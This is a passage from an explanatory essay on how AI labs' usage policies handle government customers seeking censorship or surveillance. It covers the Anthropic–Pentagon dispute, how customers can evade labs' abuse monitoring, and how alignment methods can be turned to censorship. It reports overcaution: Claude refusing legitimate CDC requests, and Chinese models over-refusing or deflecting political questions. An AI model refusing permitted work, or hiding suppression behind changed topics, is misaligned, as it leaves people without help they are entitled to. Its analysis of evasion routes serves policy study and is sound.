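The usual reply is that independent courts and a free press distinguish democracies from hybrid regimes. The European Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, in part for allegedly denying researchers access to its data, but X can contest the fine before judges the Commission does not control. ICE's plans became public because a newspaper could print them, and *ICE social media monitoring faces First Amendment lawsuit* (Krištopaitytė, 2026) reports that the monitoring has already led to a lawsuit on free speech grounds. In Turkey, İsmail Arı spent 29 days in jail over a screenshot before a court acquitted him.

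The reply is weaker when officials apply pressure informally. The foundation cites a report in which the House Judiciary Committee counted more than 100 closed-door meetings since 2020 where EU officials pressed platforms to adopt stricter rules. The committee's majority is hostile to those rules, and regulators have ordinary reasons to meet the companies they regulate. Still, a user whose post disappears after a private conversation has no decision to appeal. India also has working courts and a lively press, yet Meta's automated notices there do not specify which order led to a post's removal.

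Courts can protect someone only if that person learns about the decision and can get a ruling before the harm is done. A vendor can help people learn about decisions by keeping its own copy of the audit logs, which record each official's requests and the posts the software flagged. It can also commit in the contract to produce these logs when an independent court asks.

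## How AI labs choose government customers

AI labs, the companies that build large AI models, face the same decision as the vendor in the invented example, but their product can do far more. A ministry can use one language model to translate letters, sort citizens' posts and write the code for a monitoring system. Export rules barely cover access to such a model, so each lab relies on its usage policy, which sets out what customers may do with its models.

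### What the policies forbid

Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, which covers the American lab's Claude models, forbids customers to "analyze or identify specific content to censor on behalf of a government organization". It also forbids them to track a person's online activities or associations without consent, unmask anonymous accounts to harass or surveil their owners, or use a model to suggest whom to investigate or arrest. Aggregated analysis, content moderation and journalism are allowed unless they are used for a forbidden purpose.

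Anthropic may tailor its usage restrictions to a government agency's mission and legal powers if it judges that the contract and safeguards adequately address the possible harm. Its earlier published exceptions let selected agencies analyse foreign intelligence but kept the bans on censorship and domestic surveillance. The current policy does not list any ban that a tailored contract must keep, so outsiders have to trust Anthropic's judgement.

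OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, do not mention censorship. Customers need OpenAI's approval to use its services for national security, law enforcement or intelligence. They may not interfere with people exercising their human rights, or monitor and profile people's private or sensitive information without authorisation. OpenAI can make exceptions for particular partners case by case.

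In its principles for national security partnerships, OpenAI says it expects to work with the United States and its allies, and concedes that some allies "may not fit neatly within a democracy-based framework". For those allies, strategic alignment may be a factor but should not be decisive, and OpenAI will also consider human rights, oversight and the risks of the particular use. It refuses to support mass domestic surveillance, which it defines to include "unauthorized or unconstrained" monitoring and retaliation against people for lawfully exercising their rights.

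Much of that definition depends on local law. A parliament in a hybrid regime can authorise monitoring, and a Turkish prosecutor would not treat a post that breached Article 217/A as a lawful exercise of rights. OpenAI's other criteria, such as the strength of a country's legal safeguards, could still rule such a partner out. But OpenAI plans to build up precedents from its decisions and share them inside the company, and has not promised to publish them.

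The April 2025 version of Microsoft's code of conduct for AI services bans unlawful surveillance and the persistent tracking of individuals without their consent. It lets police and other officials infer sensitive information about people only if they act lawfully, under judicial oversight, in a jurisdiction with "a fair and independent judiciary". For hybrid regimes, the judiciary requirement is a better test than a democracy score because courts are the institution that could stop an abuse. But Microsoft does not specify who decides whether a country's judges are independent, and the requirement covers only inferring sensitive information, not classifying posts.

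Google has the shortest rules. Its *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) forbids tracking or monitoring people without their consent, but it does not mention censorship and sets no rules for government customers. Google may make exceptions where substantial public benefits outweigh the harm, and a ministry could claim that fighting misinformation offers such benefits.

| Lab | Censorship | Monitoring people | Exceptions that could help a government |
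|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Bans picking out content to censor for a government | Bans tracking online activities without consent | Tailored contracts, if Anthropic judges the safeguards adequate |
| OpenAI | Not named, but bans interference with human rights | Bans mass domestic surveillance and unauthorised profiling from private information | Case-by-case approval |
| Microsoft | Not named, but bans filtering content in harmful ways | Bans persistent tracking without consent | Inferring sensitive information where courts are independent |
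| Google | Not named | Bans tracking or monitoring without consent | Uses with substantial public benefit |

None of the four documents lists excluded countries. Anthropic has a separate policy on the regions it serves, and a customer who gives others access in violation of that policy also violates the usage policy.

### One ministry's request

A communications ministry might ask a model to flag every public post claiming that officials altered a vote count. If the ministry uses the flags to write takedown orders, it breaks Anthropic's censorship rule, even if the claim is false. If it sends the authors' names to the police, it also breaks the rules on tracking people and suggesting investigations. If it asks only how many people are making the claim so that it can publish a rebuttal, the exemption for aggregated analysis probably applies. The hypothetical vendor reached much the same result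 by removing the names.

The other policies are less clear about takedown orders. A communications ministry is not obviously a law enforcement or national security agency, so it might not think it needs OpenAI's approval. Thailand's Anti-Fake News Center, part of a digital ministry, could make that argument. Public posts are also not clearly "private or sensitive" information. The ministry could still break the rule on human rights, but a reviewer would have to decide that suppressing the claim violates those rights. Google's ban on monitoring more clearly covers the list of authors than the list of posts.

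Even Anthropic's rule would be hard to apply if a platform in India used Claude to find copies of a post that an official had ordered it to remove. The platform could accurately call this content moderation, and its critics could just as accurately call it censorship on behalf of a government.

### How labs catch violations

A lab that hosts its own models can check what customers send to them. Anthropic's Safeguards Team does this and can warn customers or limit or end their access. Google combines automated detection with human review, according to its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* help page. Its Trust and Safety Team does the checking for developers who use Gemini models, according to Google's *Abuse monitoring*.

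Systems that detect abuse work best when the text of a request reveals it, as with a request for malware, but a censor's request may look ordinary. A fact-checking newsroom and an information ministry can both send the same post with the same instruction to flag claims about vote counts, and differ only in what they do with the answer.

The volume would not stand out either. The Thai Center screened about 110,000 messages a day in the summer of 2026. If each message and its instructions came to 500 tokens, the units of text labs bill for, the daily total would be 55 million tokens. At an illustrative price of one dollar per million tokens, that would cost $55 a day, about what a small software company might spend. A lab therefore has to know who the customer is, and a customer can hide that by buying through a contractor.

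OpenAI has banned users who described their plans to ChatGPT. In February 2025 it reported banning accounts, apparently from China, that had used ChatGPT to debug code and write sales pitches for a social media monitoring tool. That October it reported banning others that had asked for help with plans and promotional material for similar systems. OpenAI's investigators could see these conversations, but they thought the tool in the February case ran on Llama, Meta's open-weight model. The ban stopped its developers from using ChatGPT for writing and coding, but the tool itself could keep working.

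Blocking requests by their content can also harm legitimate customers. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem. Public health agencies have good reasons to ask about dangerous diseases, and fact-checkers have to ask about election lies, so a lab that doesn't consider who the customer is will refuse some requests from customers it wants to help.

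Labs have the least control when a government runs a model on its own systems. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes the version of Claude that the US Defense Department used. Its monitoring software recorded a risk score for each prompt but could not intervene, and Anthropic could not see the scores. Anthropic could not directly see how the department used the model, so its restrictions existed only in the contract. These details became public because the two sides went to court, but most other information about government deployments is secret.

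### Anthropic against the Defense Department

Anthropic's ban on surveillance had already frustrated the FBI, the Secret Service and Immigration and Customs Enforcement in 2025, according to Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump's America*. Anthropic had also reworded its rules on law enforcement, and maintained in its *Usage Policy Update* that the new wording did not change what the company allowed.

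The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, was a larger customer. It had used a special version of Claude since March 2025 and signed an agreement worth up to $200 million that July. The department's terms were already looser than the commercial policy and allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop every remaining restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped all but its restrictions on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

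Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run lethal weapons by itself. He also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. For example, analysing everybody's public posts may be legal, because lawmakers once assumed that no agency had the staff to do it.

| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| 24 February | Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gives Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept |
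| 26 February | Anthropic refuses |
| 27 February | President Trump orders all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth bars defence contractors from doing business with it |
| 3 March | Hegseth formally declares Claude a supply chain risk |
| 9 March | Anthropic sues in two courts |
| 27 August | The federal court in California rules for Anthropic |
| 25 September | The federal appeals court in Washington rules for the government, two to one |
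| 13 October | Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear the case |

Hegseth also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which can compel companies to supply what the country needs. The court in California noted that this threat implied Anthropic was essential to national security, which contradicted the other threat's implication that it was a danger.

The government then defended the label by arguing that Anthropic might tamper with its models, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. It later backed away from the claim that Anthropic could access deployed systems, and conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than any other model whose workings nobody can fully inspect. Judge Rita Lin concluded that the remaining motive was to punish Anthropic for criticising the government, in violation of the First Amendment,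 and that the government had not given Anthropic the hearing the Constitution requires. Anthropic said it was pleased with the ruling and still wanted to work with the government, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

The Washington case concerned a different statute, a 2018 law on the security of federal purchasing. In April, the court refused to suspend the label. According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, the court said that Anthropic faced a "relatively contained" financial loss, while a suspension would have put judges in charge of military purchases during an active conflict. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that in September the majority held that the department had ample support for treating Claude in its information systems as a security risk. Reuters' *US appeals court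 upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) called the ruling a victory for Trump and the Pentagon.

Anthropic argues in its rehearing petition that the D.C. Circuit's ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in mid-November (Krumins and Ligon, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, 2026). Morse thought the full court would probably rehear it, because the court had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). For now, the department may keep Claude out of its own systems, but the California ruling rejects the much broader ban on contractors.

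Anthropic refused to give way and lost the customer. OpenAI took the work instead, according to EFF, an American digital rights group. After users and employees protested, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the first agreement "opportunistic and sloppy", and the company added wording on domestic surveillance. EFF cited early reports that removals of the ChatGPT app had risen by nearly 300 percent. Anthropic's refusal did not stop the department from getting AI, but it probably led to a stricter contract with a competitor. However, the new wording relies heavily on existing law, which Amodei had objected was out of date.

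Both sides argued about the surveillance of Americans. Neither of Anthropic's two remaining restrictions would have stopped an American agency from analysing the posts of Turks or Bangladeshis, and the terms expressly allowed foreign intelligence work. In the United States, a judge could also rule against the president and a company could publish its objections. A Turkish developer that refused a request from the presidency would have far less protection.

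### Who should decide

When a lab decides which governments to supply, an agency's own record is a better guide than its country's. Sania and colleagues found that centralised systems under executive authorities, particularly in security and military institutions, often escape formal oversight. A country's record is as imprecise a guide for a lab as a democracy index is for a software vendor. The customer that put Anthropic under the most pressure was its own government, which no lab had blacklisted. There is still a good case for refusing certain governments outright because of their record when they want the model on their own servers, because choosing the customer is then the last decision the lab controls.

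Judging each use is fairer, and most of the policies attempt it. A health ministry can then buy what a police intelligence unit cannot. However, a customer describes its plans when it signs and may change them before an election. It is also hard to tell who is responsible when a lab supplies a model, a contractor builds an application and a ministry runs it. Sania and colleagues describe this as a way for fragmented systems to avoid accountability. OpenAI requires approval for middlemen who give others direct access to its models, but not for developers who build a model into their own applications. Those developers must still follow OpenAI's rules, but OpenAI does not have to review them first.

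Others think these decisions belong to elected governments and the laws they pass. Joel Thayer of AFPI, a think tank close to the Trump administration, argued that a company may decline the government's business but cannot become part of military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". This objection is serious because nobody elected the labs, and a general should not have to ask a company's permission during a battle. Amodei accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions.

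A lab that declines a sale does not stop a government from getting a similar tool, because the government can buy from another supplier. Judge Lin likewise treated it as undisputed that the department could choose its own supplier. Deferring to the law makes much less sense in a hybrid regime, where the law itself may be used to censor. In Turkey, "all lawful uses" would include finding posts to prosecute under Article 217/A. Export law also offers little guidance.

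OpenAI argues in its principles for selling with safeguards. Engagement can help agencies, courts and auditors understand the technology, and a supplier involved in an agency's discussions can point out uses for which AI is not ready. A ministry that buys from a careful lab may also accept audit logs that a less careful lab would never request. This position depends on the lab having influence over the customer, and the Anthropic case suggests how quickly a large customer can gain influence over the lab instead. By the end of the negotiations, Anthropic had dropped most of its restrictions, and the department had not accepted either of the two that remained. Hegseth told the company that he had many other suppliers to choose from.

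A smaller government may have less bargaining power, especially if it needs the lab's hosted service. The lab keeps its influence only if it can see how the customer uses the model and is willing to withdraw. Cellebrite was willing to withdraw from Serbia, but it did not detect the abuse before Amnesty International's researchers did.

The last position is that refusing a government customer achieves little because anyone can download an open-weight model. This is largely right for sorting public posts. A ministry can run a classifier such as CoPE itself, as the Turkish presidency does with its own models. The Chinese-linked tool that OpenAI investigated seems to have used a downloaded model for its main job and ChatGPT for supporting tasks. Pakistan's change of web-filter suppliers also supports the argument.

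A lab's refusal can still cause a delay, which matters most before an election. A ministry that downloads an open-weight model must build the rest of the system itself. Stronger hosted models could speed up that work, so a lab's refusal to help with the software may matter more than its refusal to classify posts. However, a lab that has released a model's weights cannot keep a promise to withdraw the model from a government it comes to distrust.

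### Alignment methods in a censor's hands

Labs refuse requests partly by training their models to refuse them. The training methods are part of alignment, the work of making a model behave as its developers intend. Ball and Hackemann argue in *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) that the same methods work for whoever decides how the model should behave. For example, a developer can use them to train a model to withhold the history of a massacre as well as instructions for a bomb.

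They go through three points at which a developer can exert control:

| Point of control | How a censor could use it | Effort | Depth of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the training data | Leave out an event or a point of view | Very high | Fundamental, because the model never learns the material |
| Training after that, with human ratings or written principles | Reward official answers and refusals | Moderate to high | Persistent, but further training can undo it |
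| Instructions and filters while the model runs | Add a hidden instruction or block an answer | Low | Superficial |

Most of the evidence cited comes from China, and much of it from press reports. Regulators there reportedly require developers to test models on 20,000 to 70,000 questions and to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that a model must refuse, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Reporters saw one Chinese chatbot produce an answer critical of Xi Jinping and then replace it with a refusal, presumably because a filter had caught it. The American example is Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company. Changes to its hidden instructions apparently shifted its answers towards Musk's views and led it to praise Hitler.

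Censorship can also spread without anyone ordering it. Some Western models give censored answers to prompts in simplified Chinese, which Ball and Hackemann attribute to the Chinese government's influence over the available training text. The Turkish presidency's dataset could have a similar, smaller effect if a developer trains on its verdicts without noting who made them.

These examples show that governments and owners use the methods in this way. They do not show how much recent alignment research has added, and a state that wants to control chatbots could ban foreign ones instead. Ball and Hackemann acknowledge this objection and do not want the research to stop, since models without safeguards have also harmed people. They ask for independent tests of what models suppress, disclosure of how developers trained them, and enough competing models that users can switch. Their concern extends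 beyond China. Citing Freedom House, they list Thailand among the countries with reports of state intervention or attempts to develop models that follow the government's political agenda.

### Restrictions that travel with a model

*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a government's political priorities appear in what a model refuses. Earlier research on Chinese social media had found that censors often tolerate criticism of the government but remove posts that could help people act together. The team asked ten open-weight models from the United States, China and elsewhere for help with political tasks.

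Comparing the models' overall refusal rates was unreliable because the gap between Chinese and other models depended on which ones the team included, so the team also compared each model with itself. In one experiment, it kept the request the same and changed only the place, to China, a foreign democracy or an invented country. The Chinese models refused substantially more often when the place was China, which general caution about politics would not explain.

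Another experiment varied whether the request would help people organise and whether it supported or opposed the government. Helping people organise affected refusals more than political direction did. The Chinese models were more likely to refuse requests to mobilise people even when the activity was peaceful and pro-government. The theory of censorship predicts this result, but a simple ban on criticism would not explain it.

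The Chinese models also refused some criticism unrelated to organising, although they could tell criticism from organising. Liu and colleagues suggest that a developer risks more by allowing forbidden material than by refusing too much, the same incentive that leads platforms in India to remove lawful posts. In Chinese, the models more often changed the subject instead of refusing openly. The strictest models were not the hardest to trick with a reworded request.

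The experiments are better evidence that these patterns exist than that Chinese regulation caused them. They cannot establish the cause, as the team says, because a model's origin also determines its training data and design. The open-weight Chinese models showed the same sensitivity to China. Unlike a filter on a company's servers, which affects only people who use that service, a restriction in the weights stays in every copy of the model until someone trains it out.

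A newspaper in Dhaka that downloads one of these Chinese models could therefore find that it answers freely about Bangladesh's government but refuses a question about protests in China. The experiments did not test requests that named Bangladesh, but the Chinese models were more willing to help when the request concerned a foreign place. Bangladesh's information ministry could download the same model, which would probably refuse few of its requests about Bangladeshi politics.
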